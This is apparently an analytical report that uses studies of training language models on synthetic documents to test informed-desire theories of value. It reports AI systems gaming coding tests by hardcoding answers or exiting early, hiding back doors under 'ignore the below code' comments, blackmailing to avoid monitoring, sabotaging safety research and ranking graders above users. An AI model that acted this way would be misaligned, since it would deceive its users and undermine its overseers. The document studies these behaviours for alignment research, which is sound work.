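| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Yes |

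The probe may have detected that a claim came from strange documents, so the last column doesn't show that the model disbelieves the claim. The probe seems to have relied partly on features of the model's activity that respond to hypothetical scenarios or to how ordinary a text is, and the synthetic documents contain more expressions of surprise than normal web pages do.

The most plausible claims passed every test, and they come closer than anything else in this literature to working like the model's other knowledge. But all of them concern isolated facts about the world. Slocum and colleagues note that they did not test beliefs about what is good or acceptable, which are the beliefs a developer would most like to implant with documents about values.

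### Acting on a claim the model rejects

After training on documents about inverse-cube gravity, Haiku used the inverse-cube law to solve a physics problem. But when Wang and colleagues showed it both versions of the law of gravity, it identified the inverse-cube version as false.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on documents stating that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". They then instructed the model to hide back doors (secret security holes) in its users' code. The model sometimes acted on the claim by putting such a comment above its back doors, even though it almost never chose the claim when asked to pick between it and the truth.

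People also sometimes act on claims they don't believe on reflection. Someone who knows that the kitchen clock is ten minutes fast may still hurry when they look at it. The parallel is limited, because Wang and colleagues got the same comments by stating the claim in the prompt, and a model told to hide back doors may just try whatever it has been offered. Still, the case shows that documents can give a model a premise to act on even if the model doesn't agree with it on reflection.

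According to *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that a researcher could easily check. Haiku tended to calculate with the cubic law of gravity but to reject it in a direct comparison, and on this view there may be no further fact about whether it "really" believed the law. The tendency that matters for a study of behaviour is the one that operates when the model acts, and direct questions often measure a different one.

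### Documents that deny what they describe

Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that documents can affect a model even when they are labelled as false. The documents carried warnings at the start and end that the claim was untrue, but the models came to believe the claim anyway. The researchers call this negation neglect.

One possible reason is that the training loss weights every token equally, and a long article describing an invented event has far more tokens about the event than about its being made up. Training makes all of those tokens more probable, and nothing in the loss specifically trains the model to treat the event as one that did not happen.

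Models also handle negation poorly when it appears in the prompt. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negated version in 37–71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Some components inside the models respond to negation by suppressing the original answer and promoting an alternative, such as Paris. The study concerns prompts, not training, but it makes negation neglect less surprising. If a model represents a denial as the claim plus a correction, it could easily retain the claim and lose the correction.

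The form of a denial seems to matter. In some small experiments, gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, found that merely stating that a document was false mostly had little effect on models' belief in it. Belief fell significantly when the text attributed the document to a known fiction writer or cited a credible expert who rejected it. Ordinary writing includes many novels and disputes between experts, but very few confident articles labelled as entirely false. Models may therefore respond more to doubts in a familiar form, much as GPT-3 learned which of two news outlets to trust.

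Another researcher tested for negation neglect with reward hacking in an informal project lasting a couple of days. One group of Qwen models trained on descriptions of three ways to cheat on coding tests, and another trained on the same descriptions with warnings that they were false. When asked about reward hacking, both groups mentioned the cheats far more often than the original model did. Both also learned to cheat at broadly similar rates during reinforcement learning on flawed coding problems, while models trained on neither set did not learn to cheat.

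This is weak evidence that either set of documents encouraged cheating. There were only two runs in each group, and the models without documents spent most of their training learning to keep their answers short and correctly laid out. The models that did cheat wrote the expected answers straight into their code instead of using the more complicated tricks in the documents. The project does provide evidence that the warnings failed to stop the models from learning the content.

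These results suggest that repetition can have some of its effects on a language model even if the model doesn't believe the claim being repeated, including when the text contains a warning not to believe it. Brandt, by contrast, wanted a person both to go over a fact many times and to have no doubts about it while doing so.

### Why learning to cheat can make a model worse in general

Conversely, a model can assent to a claim in every way researchers know how to test and still not be guided by it. The evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

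MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks whose tests were easy to cheat. The models learned to cheat and also began to do things the training had never rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. Ordinary safety training removed the problem in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of the model as an agent.

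Another remedy, inoculation prompting, worked better. Developers add a sentence to the training prompt that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but the wider misconduct was 75–90% lower in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude.

MacDiarmid and colleagues think that models learn from pretraining text to associate cheating with bad conduct in general. Because of this association, a model that learns to cheat against its developers' wishes also picks up other bad conduct. If the developers permit the cheating, the association no longer applies. Similarly, you would learn something about a man's character from seeing him punch someone in the street, but not from seeing him do it in a boxing ring.

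### A model that approved of hacking

An inoculation prompt has to be present during the training it protects against. Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could give the same protection in advance. They generated about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) set in a world where AI developers have come to value reward hacking because it exposes flaws in their tests. One is a magazine article dated 2035 about how the industry "learned to love the hack". They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones.

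They then tested the model's belief in eleven ways, many adapted from Slocum and colleagues. They asked it directly for its opinion of reward hacking, and tested it indirectly by asking which professional qualifications an engineer moving into AI safety should get. They told it that it had been trained on something false, had it criticise its own answers, and had another model argue with it. They also showed it examples of cheating from the later reinforcement learning and asked whether this was good behaviour for an AI. On every test, the model expressed the belief more than the original Llama did. On average, it was even more favourable to the cheating than the original Llama was when given an inoculation prompt.

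The reinforcement learning used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct solution would fail. The prompt described two ways to cheat: ending the program before the tests run, and writing the expected answers into the code. Some of the models without documents also had an inoculation prompt, such as one containing "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".

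Afterwards, Jose and Stastny measured misconduct by averaging ten scores. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system to monitor it, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

The models with the inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Among models that had learned to cheat without the prompt, the five runs without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55. So the models that had learned to approve of hacking became more misaligned than those that had not.

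Those ranges exaggerate what the model learned from cheating, because the documents had already made it worse on one test. Before any reinforcement learning, its score on the monitoring scenario had gone from about 0 to about 0.9. That alone would put its average at roughly 0.36, as high as the worst run without documents. Jose and Stastny are not sure why this happened, and mention that critics have called that kind of scenario unrealistic. Leaving it out gives a fairer comparison:

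| | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Documents approving of hacking | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The increase was about four times as large with the documents. When Jose and Stastny trained the document model on a version of the problems that it couldn't cheat on, its score rose only to 0.334, so most of the increase came from learning to cheat rather than from further training itself. The table also shows that there was little emergent misalignment to prevent on these nine measures. The documents' failure to protect the model is less surprising than the fact that they seem to have made it more vulnerable.

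The documents also made the model start cheating sooner, but this probably doesn't explain the difference. By the end of training, both kinds of model cheated in nearly all their replies. Once every reply to a problem earns the same score, this form of reinforcement learning barely changes the model, so the models that started earlier did not get much extra training in cheating.

### Adding an association or overriding one

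Jose and Stastny ran a second experiment to check whether their documents could influence later training at all. They wrote about 19,000 documents stating that AI systems that game their rewards also tend to be consequentialists, meaning they judge actions by their outcomes. In one, a museum label describes a study of 137 models that found a correlation of 0.89. They trained Llama on these documents and then taught it to cheat on the same coding problems.

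The resulting model gave consequentialist reasons for its answers to ethical questions much more often than before. Neither the documents alone nor learning to cheat without them had this effect. As in the cheese experiment, the documents determined what the model learned from training that never mentioned the second trait.

Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association to a model much more easily than they can override an existing one. Llama had no strong association between cheating and consequentialism. But it had presumably learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text that cheating goes with other bad conduct, and 200 million tokens of documents may have been too few to change that, though they did change the model's statements about cheating. If this is right, a model's opinions are easier to change than the associations beneath them, and tests of opinion will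 overstate how effective document training is.

This explanation fits both experiments, but the comparison is confounded because the two sets of documents differ in more than whether an association already existed. The ones about consequentialism describe what kind of AI system cheats, while the others mainly describe why cheating is useful. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that those others also try to add a link between hacking and helpfulness. And "too weak to override" predicts that the documents would make no difference or help a little, not that they would do harm.

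### What else could have gone wrong

*The documents may have strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment that they were meant to break.* Jose and Stastny suggest this, and it is the only explanation here that directly predicts the harm. Negation neglect makes it more plausible. The magazine article describes a framework that treats reward hacking "not as a symptom of misalignment" but as useful information. A model that learns mainly from which ideas occur together could learn from such a sentence to associate hacking with misalignment. It would also have learned the favourable opinion, and would give it when asked.

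Some of the other findings fit this explanation. One of the inoculation prompts worked unreliably on the document model, although its message matched the documents. The documents also raised misconduct before the model had learned to cheat, though mainly in the monitoring scenario, and diluting them to 1% of the mixture did not reduce that misconduct. If the explanation is correct, the experiment is poor evidence that overriding is hard, because the documents would have added an association, but the wrong one. A good test of the explanation would be to use documents that describe hacking as routine software testing and never mention misalignment or safety.

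*The model may have learned a different lesson about hacking.* The documents praise AI systems that find a loophole and report it. The example that Jose and Stastny print contrasts finding such gaps openly, which lets people correct them, with exploiting them silently. Llama then learned to cheat silently. A model that had internalized the documents could conclude that it was now the bad kind of hacker, and would have a sharper idea of what that meant because of them. But the model rated examples of the actual cheating more favourably than the original Llama did, so it can't have drawn the distinction very firmly. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific cheats might have worked better.

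*The belief may have been inactive during training.* An inoculation prompt is in the model's context every time it cheats, whereas a belief learned from documents has to become active, and Højmark and Scheurer found that it often doesn't. The training prompt may also have countered the belief, because it said that AI developers try to make their tests robust, which suggests that they would rather the model did not cheat. All eleven belief tests mention hacking or something close to it, so none of them shows whether the belief was active while Llama was writing code. An inactive belief could well explain why the documents gave no protection, but not why they made things worse.

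*The prompt may protect less than it appears to.* In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model then behaved well on ordinary questions without a prompt, but misbehaved again under prompts as innocent as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The inoculation had partly confined the bad behaviour to certain contexts instead of preventing it. Documents can't do this, because they leave no cue in the prompt for the model to associate with the behaviour. If so, the contrast between prompt and documents depends less on how deeply the model believes them than on whether the tests include the right cue.

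It is unclear how far this applies to reinforcement learning, which Dubiński and colleagues did not study. They found that the hidden misconduct was weaker when the model trained on its own outputs and on written reasoning, as it does in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, with the original training prompt restored, the misconduct rate was 11.6% for a model trained on its own replies and 21.6% for one trained on another model's.

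*Document training may do general damage.* Wang and colleagues found almost no loss of ability in Haiku and Llama, but *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites later work in which the method harmed both capabilities and the coherence of a model's preferences. A less coherent model might misbehave more for reasons unrelated to what it had read. However, the model trained on problems that couldn't be cheated had read the same documents and still scored much lower on misbehavior, which counts against general damage as the main cause.

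Jose and Stastny used one base model, one set of coding problems and four or five runs per condition, which is not enough to choose between these explanations. Researchers could test the explanations directly by first training a model on documents that link two unrelated traits, as in the consequentialism experiment, and then on a second collection that denies the link. If the second collection overrode the link when it was as large as the first, a developer would only need enough documents to override an association. If the link grew stronger the more often the documents denied it, the problem would be in how models learn from denials, and more documents of the same kind would make it worse.

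## What the findings imply for information-based accounts

On an information-based account, a developer who wants to respect an AI system's values should ask what the system would want if it knew all the relevant facts. But a language model learns facts by training on text, and that training can also change its dispositions. Teaching the model the relevant facts to find out what it would want might therefore alter the values the developer was trying to respect.

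Neither the philosophers nor the alignment researchers discussed so far turn this worry into an argument. Brandt's critics wrote about people, and the researchers mostly want to know whether their models will be safe. The following argument is this report's own and combines ideas from both literatures.

### The argument

1. An informed agent's values are those that survive exposure to the facts or that such exposure produces.
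2. In a language model, exposure to text can install dispositions whose content comes from the text.
3. Opposed texts install opposed dispositions.
4. So information-based accounts do not fix which values an informed AI keeps.

The first premise is Brandt's 1979 definition, with "values" in place of "rational desires". The second and third have fairly good support. In the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, a model nearly always followed the charter or nearly always hired the cheapest crew, depending on its documents. The effects are often much smaller, and in OpenAI's tests of chat and agent behaviour, documents about good and bad AI mostly had similar effects. But the premises only require that text can have opposed effects.

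The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, that opposed texts could both count as exposure to the facts. The first premise is about facts, while the second and third are about text. If one article states that Claude never games its rewards and another states that it always does, they can't both be true, so a fully informed model would not have learned both.

Someone might also object that a theory need not settle the answer, because there may be no exact truth about what is good for someone, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. That is a fair reply to an argument about borderline cases, but it is less convincing if the theory implies that both a value and its opposite are good for the same agent and provides no basis for choosing between them.

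### How close the experiments come to Brandt's test

The table compares the main studies with four of Brandt's conditions.

| Study | True documents? | No evaluative language? | No reward? | Intrinsic change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues, reward hacking | No | Mostly | Yes | Unclear |
| Tice and colleagues, AI in dilemmas | No, invented cases | Probably not | Yes | Unclear |
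| Højmark and colleagues, grader's preferences | No | Mostly | Doubtful | No sign of it |
| Li and colleagues, self-preservation | Partly | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Baines and colleagues, shipping clerk | No, invented world | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| Kutasov and colleagues, Claude's constitution | Partly | No | Yes | Unclear |

The entries under "no reward" describe the main result in each study, before any later reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues' entry is doubtful because their documents state what will earn the model a high score. Brandt would allow this as information about consequences but would not allow anyone to offer a reward for changing a desire, and here the information is hard to separate from such an offer.

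None of the studies meets all four conditions. The documents that are most plausibly true, because they report a statement of values that someone really wrote, are also the most evaluative. "Anthropic wants Claude to be honest" is a plain report, but the articles built around it also explain why honesty is admirable. Some of their effect may also come from Anthropic's prestige, an influence that Brandt excluded.

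A closer test would train a model on dry, accurate reports of its own measured behaviour, then vary the incentives to see whether any new disposition was only a means to something else. None of these studies did this, so they show that training on text can change a model's dispositions, but none is a case of cognitive psychotherapy.

### The documents were false

The obvious objection is that most of these models were misinformed, so their behaviour is no evidence of what an informed agent would want.

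One reply is that the training loss contains no term for truth, so accurate articles should change a model in much the same way as false ones. This is a good defence of the second premise but not of the third, because it gives no example of two opposed texts that are both true.

A model can acquire values from statements about what its developer wants. In Li and colleagues' cheese experiment, the researchers wrote both specifications and used each to train a model, so a document could have truthfully reported either one. Two models could therefore each know the whole truth about their own developers and still acquire different values.

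Brandt could accept this, because the two models would know different facts. But it would make his test much less useful. Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a developer has given its model good values, and asks what the model would want if it were fully informed. If learning the developer's intentions makes the model adopt them, the outsider only finds out what the developer intended and gets no independent check on whether those values are good.

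The same truths might also have different effects depending on their amount or order. Brandt asks for repetition but does not say when to stop. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, reward hacking peaked after about 59 million tokens of pro-hacking documents and was lower by the end of training. They don't know why, but suggest that the learning rate schedule may be responsible. Tice and colleagues found that documents about badly behaved AI caused a lasting increase in bad choices only when they came late in training. Order may not fully explain this, because documents spread throughout training are also more numerous.

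Philosophers have found a similar problem with people. Sobel once argued that nobody could know perfectly in advance what all their possible first kisses would be like, because a person who had already experienced several could not experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone would. Some information changes the person who receives it, so there may be no neutral order in which to take it all in. Even so, Sobel still thinks informed-desire theories are the best available.

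### Descriptions that make themselves true

Opposed texts can both be true in a third way when they describe the model's own behaviour. If a model's behaviour depends on what it reads about itself, a description can become true because the model has read it.

For example, if everyone hears that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, whereas if they hear that it is sound, they leave their money in and it survives. Either report would be true if people believed it, so a rule against spreading falsehoods would not settle which one to publish.

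Let *x* be the rate of reward hacking that the documents attribute to a model, and *f*(*x*) the rate at which the model hacks after training on them. The documents are accurate only if

f(x) = x.

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Requiring the description to be true narrows the choice to a single description if there is only one fixed point, but not if there are several.

Hu and colleagues tested only the two ends of the scale. Their XL model hacked 3.5% of the time after documents stating that Claude never hacks, and 9.1% of the time after documents stating that it always hacks when it can. Suppose that the rates in between lie on a straight line. The slope is then (9.1 − 3.5) / 100 = 0.056, and in percentages

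f(x) = 3.5 + 0.056x.

Setting f(x) equal to x gives

x = 3.5 / (1 − 0.056) ≈ 3.7.

On this assumption, only an article that put the rate at about 3.7% would be true of a model trained on it, because the slope is far below 1. Raising the described rate by ten points raises the real rate by only about half a point, so any higher figure would overstate the model's real rate.

Repeated corrections would also reach this figure quickly. The line predicts that the original model would hack 4.0% of the time if the researchers retrained it on documents that reported the 9.1% rate, and 3.7% of the time if they retrained it on documents that reported the 4.0% rate.

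The result hardly depends on whether the model takes "always" literally. If the model interpreted the articles to mean that Claude hacks half the time, the slope would be 0.112 and the fixed point 3.9%. The slope would reach 1 only if the model interpreted "always" as 5.6% of the time.

This calculation is only an illustration. Hu and colleagues did not make it, and two points can't show whether a line is straight. The two collections also describe different goals and training environments, so the gap between 3.5% and 9.1% can't be attributed to a stated rate alone. Nobody has tested whether a model that reads "30%" behaves differently from one that reads "60%". The articles may not have covered everything that the test counted as a hack.

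A steeper response would still have a single fixed point as long as its slope stayed below 1. In Tice and colleagues' study, the model chose the bad action on 9% of the article questions after documents about well-behaved AI and on 51% after documents about badly behaved AI. Treating those documents as describing bad-action rates of 0% and 100% gives a slope of 0.42 and a fixed point of about 16%. This calculation is even rougher because the models were also trained on a lot of ordinary text about AI.

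Several fixed points would require a curve that rises steeply somewhere. For example, a model might hack 4% of the time after reading any figure below 30%, but 90% of the time after reading any figure above 60%, because it then comes to see itself as a hacker. Either 4% or 90% would be true of a model that had read that figure. If the curve has no jumps, there would also be a third true figure between 30% and 60%, but it would be unstable. A report slightly above this figure would lead to a hacking rate higher than the one reported, and repeated corrections to the report would end at 90%.

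Rewarding a model after training it on the documents could produce a curve like that. In Berglund and colleagues' Pangolin experiment, reward turned a small difference between two models' training documents into a large difference in their behavior. A copy trained on the claim that Pangolin answers in English might well have kept answering in English, which would have made that claim true too. But Berglund and colleagues didn't test this, and Brandt's procedure excludes reward.

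People may also have several fixed points. Baker argues in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire* that a person's judgement about what they most want can help make itself true. Someone torn between teaching and nursing might conclude that they really want to teach, and that conclusion might settle the matter. If they would have been equally right to conclude that they wanted to be a nurse, the facts did not determine the answer. Information-based accounts would then face this problem for people as well as for language models.

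The figures for XL, though, support information-based accounts, and suggest that a model told only the truth about how often it reward hacks would settle at one low rate. The argument is stronger for statements of a developer's intentions, which can be true whatever the model does.

Claude's constitution is partly a statement of that kind, but Anthropic also hopes that Claude will come to fit it. Askell and colleagues write that its content "directly shapes" Claude's behaviour. In the announcement *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic explains that Claude uses the constitution to generate training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses, which can help later models fit its description. A sentence such as "Claude cares about honesty" may therefore describe Claude, express a plan for it and form part of its training. If the sentence is true of a later model,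 that may be because earlier models used it to generate training data.

### Training is not reflection

Brandt's agent thinks about the facts, but a model in training does not, because an outside procedure adjusts its weights to make it predict the articles better. A defender of Brandt could say that this is closer to brain surgery than to learning something and changing one's mind.

Brandt can't easily make this objection, because his own theory explains the change by conditioning. Piper argues in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that he confuses conditioning with rational deliberation. She thinks he shows at most how to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational from irrational ones. If she is right, Brandt can't dismiss document training merely because it works by association.

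He does require that the *content* of the information cause the change. Hu and colleagues' experiment nearly meets this requirement, because their two collections shared a vocabulary but moved the most capable models in opposite directions.

In one way, language models suit Brandt's theory better than people do. Sennett objected that facts might change a person's desires only by disrupting the way desires normally form, but language models normally form dispositions by training on text. However, training on fiction changes their dispositions equally well, which is a problem for Brandt's theory.

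Brandt could point to timing instead. He wanted people to bring the facts to mind while thinking about the thing they desire, and a model trained on a magazine article about reward hacking is not doing a task at the time. This difference is real, and it could be tested by having a model write out the relevant facts in tempting situations and then training it on what it wrote. The results so far are not encouraging, since one of Baines and colleagues' models quoted its charter word for word while reasoning and then hired the cheapest crew anyway.

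Michael Smith has a stronger version of the objection, because his ideal agent must deliberate correctly, and no amount of learned association guarantees that. A follower of Smith can therefore say that these models never met the condition. The experiments also don't test his claim that fully rational agents converge, because their models were trained on different documents.

### The new behaviour was only a means

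Much of the evidence about graders is consistent with models applying an old disposition to a new belief. For example, Højmark and colleagues' copy of o3 from late in training kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. Information-based accounts allow for such results.

The results also don't show that o3 wanted the grader's approval for its own sake. In one published transcript, an o3 checkpoint names evaluators and graders as its highest priority, above the user's instructions, but the researchers chose this transcript as a striking example.

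The shipping clerk is a more promising case. The crew selected under the charter usually costs about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues varied this difference, and the charter-trained model kept choosing the charter's crew as it became more expensive. People who keep choosing something as its price rises often value it for its own sake.

The charter ranks crews by facts such as how few runs they have had and how long they have waited, and never mentions price. A model that simply applied the ranking would therefore ignore cost, however high. Such a model is following a procedure, so its indifference to cost is little evidence of how much it values fairness. When 2% of the examples favoured the cheapest crew, the model became sensitive to price and followed the charter less as the extra cost of doing so grew. That looks more like a trade-off between two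 aims, though it might also be an unreliable mixture of two habits.

Other new dispositions have no obvious further purpose. The Qwen model learned to put a section sign in its answers when it believed someone was testing it, though the sign itself brought it no benefit. It might still have used the sign as a way to be a proper X100 model, and almost anything in these experiments could be explained similarly. A model that reads about Claude and then acts as described may have had just one disposition all along, to behave as its character would.

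### The model predicts a character

Tice and colleagues describe what they measured in roughly those terms. Their questions test how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, and they define an "alignment prior" as the range of good and bad behaviour a base model draws on when it takes on a persona. If nothing else changed, the documents altered the model's prediction about assistants, much as a novelist who learns that sailors are superstitious will write more superstitious sailors without becoming superstitious.

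This objection protects information-based accounts only by making them irrelevant to language models. If a model wants nothing, there is nothing it would want if fully informed, so a developer who hoped to respect its informed values would have none to respect. The argument would then fail because its first premise doesn't apply to language models, though Brandt could still be right about people.

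Piper, however, reads Brandt as saying that a desire is only a disposition to act, which a model's character could have. Brandt's remarks about enjoyment might still mean that a character can't have desires. The answer therefore depends on which part of his view matters more, and evidence about behaviour won't decide that.

Suppose instead that the character is the agent. Marks and colleagues speak of the Assistant's goals in much this way. Documents about the Assistant would then help determine who it is, as well as inform it. If an author adds a scene in which Hamlet has always loved sailing, the author has changed who Hamlet is, and Hamlet hasn't discovered sailing and come to like it. Likewise, two models trained on opposite accounts of Claude may be two different characters, rather than one agent that kept different values when it learned different facts.

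This seems to be the best objection to the argument. Brandt's definition refers to how careful reflection would affect a particular person's desires, and assumes that the same person is still there at the end. But if the objection is right, anyone who wants to use his theory to find out what an AI would want if it were informed would first need a way to tell informing the AI from replacing it. This is difficult because both consist of training on text.

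### Counting only what survives

The simplest repair is to drop the phrase "or be produced by" and return to Brandt's earlier definition. An informed agent's values would then be the existing desires it keeps after learning the facts, and dispositions it acquired from documents would not count as values.

Applied to people, the theory can't explain how they benefit from things they have never tried, a problem Sobel illustrates with pineapple. Most people's lives contain many such things, and the same would presumably be true of any AI that had a life.

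The repair also doesn't solve the problem, because text can remove dispositions as selectively as it adds them. In the late copy of o3, one set of documents nearly ended an existing habit of breaking promises, while the opposite set left it almost unchanged. If a desire caused that habit, then whether the desire survived depended on which documents the model had read.

Sobel discusses a more thorough version, from Hubin, which gives authority to people's actual intrinsic desires and uses information only to find the means to them. Someone who likes pleasant tastes already has a reason to eat pineapple, whether or not they know it. This version handles o3 well, since o3's interest in the grader would stay fixed while its beliefs about the grader changed.

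For a language model, though, the desires it "actually has" are those that training has given it by a certain date. A developer could choose that date, and there is no obvious reason to consider a half-trained model's desires more its own than the finished model's. Children raise a similar question, but a developer can save copies of a model every few weeks during training, which is impossible with a child.

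### Requiring the right cause

A second repair is to keep the desires that information produces, but only if it produces them in the right way. According to Sobel, a desire has authority if an accurate understanding of what the option would be like creates or sustains it. Someone who longs to marry a school sweetheart, unaware that they would make each other miserable, wants the marriage as they falsely imagine it, and in that sense doesn't want the actual marriage.

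Requiring that a model acquire a disposition by understanding its object would exclude most of the experiments. Learning that Claude always games its rewards doesn't help a model understand what gaming them would involve. Learning that a grader likes list comprehensions, or that a developer likes affordable things, doesn't help it understand those things either.

Some of Li and colleagues' material might provide the kind of information these accounts require. Their specification about self-preservation explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, which is information about what acting on that fear would be like. In one of their comparisons, models that read explanations of their rules misused those rules less than models that read only the rules. This result is only suggestive, because it could have other causes and the explanations were openly evaluative.

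The repair has three drawbacks. First, understanding in Sobel's sense includes knowing what an experience would feel like, and a language model may have no experiences. A theory for machines would have to use a less demanding kind of understanding, such as accurate predictions of what an option would lead to.

The second problem with the repair is that a strict version would exclude facts that Brandt's own central cases depend on, along with the facts about graders. These cases involve learning where a desire came from, as when an adult realises that a dislike of play began with strict parents. That is a fact about the adult's history, not about play. Brandt could answer that the history only helps the adult to see that play no longer leads to punishment, which is a fact about play. This answer works for that adult, but not for every desire with an embarrassing origin.

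Finally, researchers would have to find out what caused the change. They can't yet trace most of a model's behaviour to particular facts it has learned. They could make some progress by training two copies of a model on accurate accounts of the same option. The first copy's accounts would describe only the option's consequences, and the second's would describe only who favours it. If both copies came to prefer the option, at least the second copy's preference would not come from understanding the option better.

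Despite these drawbacks, this is the most attractive repair, because it explains why information should matter to desire and doesn't need a list of approved desires.

### Saying which facts matter

Brandt counts a fact as relevant to a desire if thinking about it would change the desire, so documents about a grader or a developer count as relevant whenever they change a model's dispositions. Piper's remedy in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* would be to judge relevance by the content of the information. Liver damage would then be relevant to heavy drinking even for a drinker who doesn't care about it, and a developer's taste in cheese might be irrelevant to a model's politics even if it influenced them.

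According to Sennett, Norman Daniels sees two demands behind Brandt's work. Ethics must rest on facts and logic alone, and a moral code must appeal to desires that people have, or would have if they were rational. Daniels argues that Brandt can't consistently meet both. A standard of relevance violates the first demand, because deciding that a drinker ought to care about liver damage is already a judgement about what is worth wanting.

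A more modest standard could require only that relevant facts be about the option itself. This would be much the same as Sobel's principle, which he thinks involves no prior view about what is good for people. But it would not help with the case of the unmoved drinker, who understands drinking perfectly well.

Brandt considers only how the person in question responds to the facts, but Sennett asks whether other people's responses matter too. If nearly everyone lost a desire on learning a certain fact, that fact would presumably be relevant even for the few who kept the desire. This approach keeps values out of the definition of relevance but works badly for language models. They learn from much the same text, and developers copy one another's methods, so agreement among a hundred models may show only that they had similar training.

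Someone has to write any stronger standard, and for an AI that would probably be the developer. This isn't necessarily bad, because a developer that stated openly which considerations should shape its model's values would at least give people something to dispute. But the model's good would then depend largely on the standard, and much less on what the model happened to want once it was informed.

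### Asking an informed adviser

Railton's theory offers a different kind of fix, because it relies on what an informed adviser wants for the original agent rather than on the adviser's own tastes. If training on a million documents gave the adviser a strong liking for list comprehensions, the adviser might well not want the original agent to share it, particularly if the adviser knew how it had acquired that liking.

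This deals well with odd side effects, but it has more trouble with values that lead a model to recommend those same values to others. A model trained to care about fairness will probably want other models to care about fairness, and one trained to care about profit may advise them to seek profit. An adviser that had read both sets of documents would know that either set could have determined its values, but it would still have to give advice using the values it ended up with.

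The adviser might also come to have little in common with the person being advised. Norlin's (1995) review explains Connie Rosati's objection to such theories, which is that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Railton agrees that it would be intolerable if someone's good did not appeal to them. Sobel replies on Railton's behalf that people needn't feel alienated from something merely because they didn't know they would like it. That reply is reasonable when the adviser recommends butter pecan ice cream, but less so when the adviser's training could have made almost any recommendation seem right.

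The fully informed adviser in Railton's theory is imaginary for people, but a developer could build a rough version for a language model. The developer could train two copies of the model on the same large, accurate collection of documents in opposite orders, then ask each what the original should come to value. If the copies had different tastes but gave the same advice, the order of the facts would not have affected the theory's answer. If each recommended its own tastes, the theory would need another way to choose between them.

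The answers would need checking against behaviour, because a model's advice, like its other opinions, can differ from what it does. Baines and colleagues' clerk kept endorsing the charter after it had mostly stopped following it, so it would presumably have recommended the charter.
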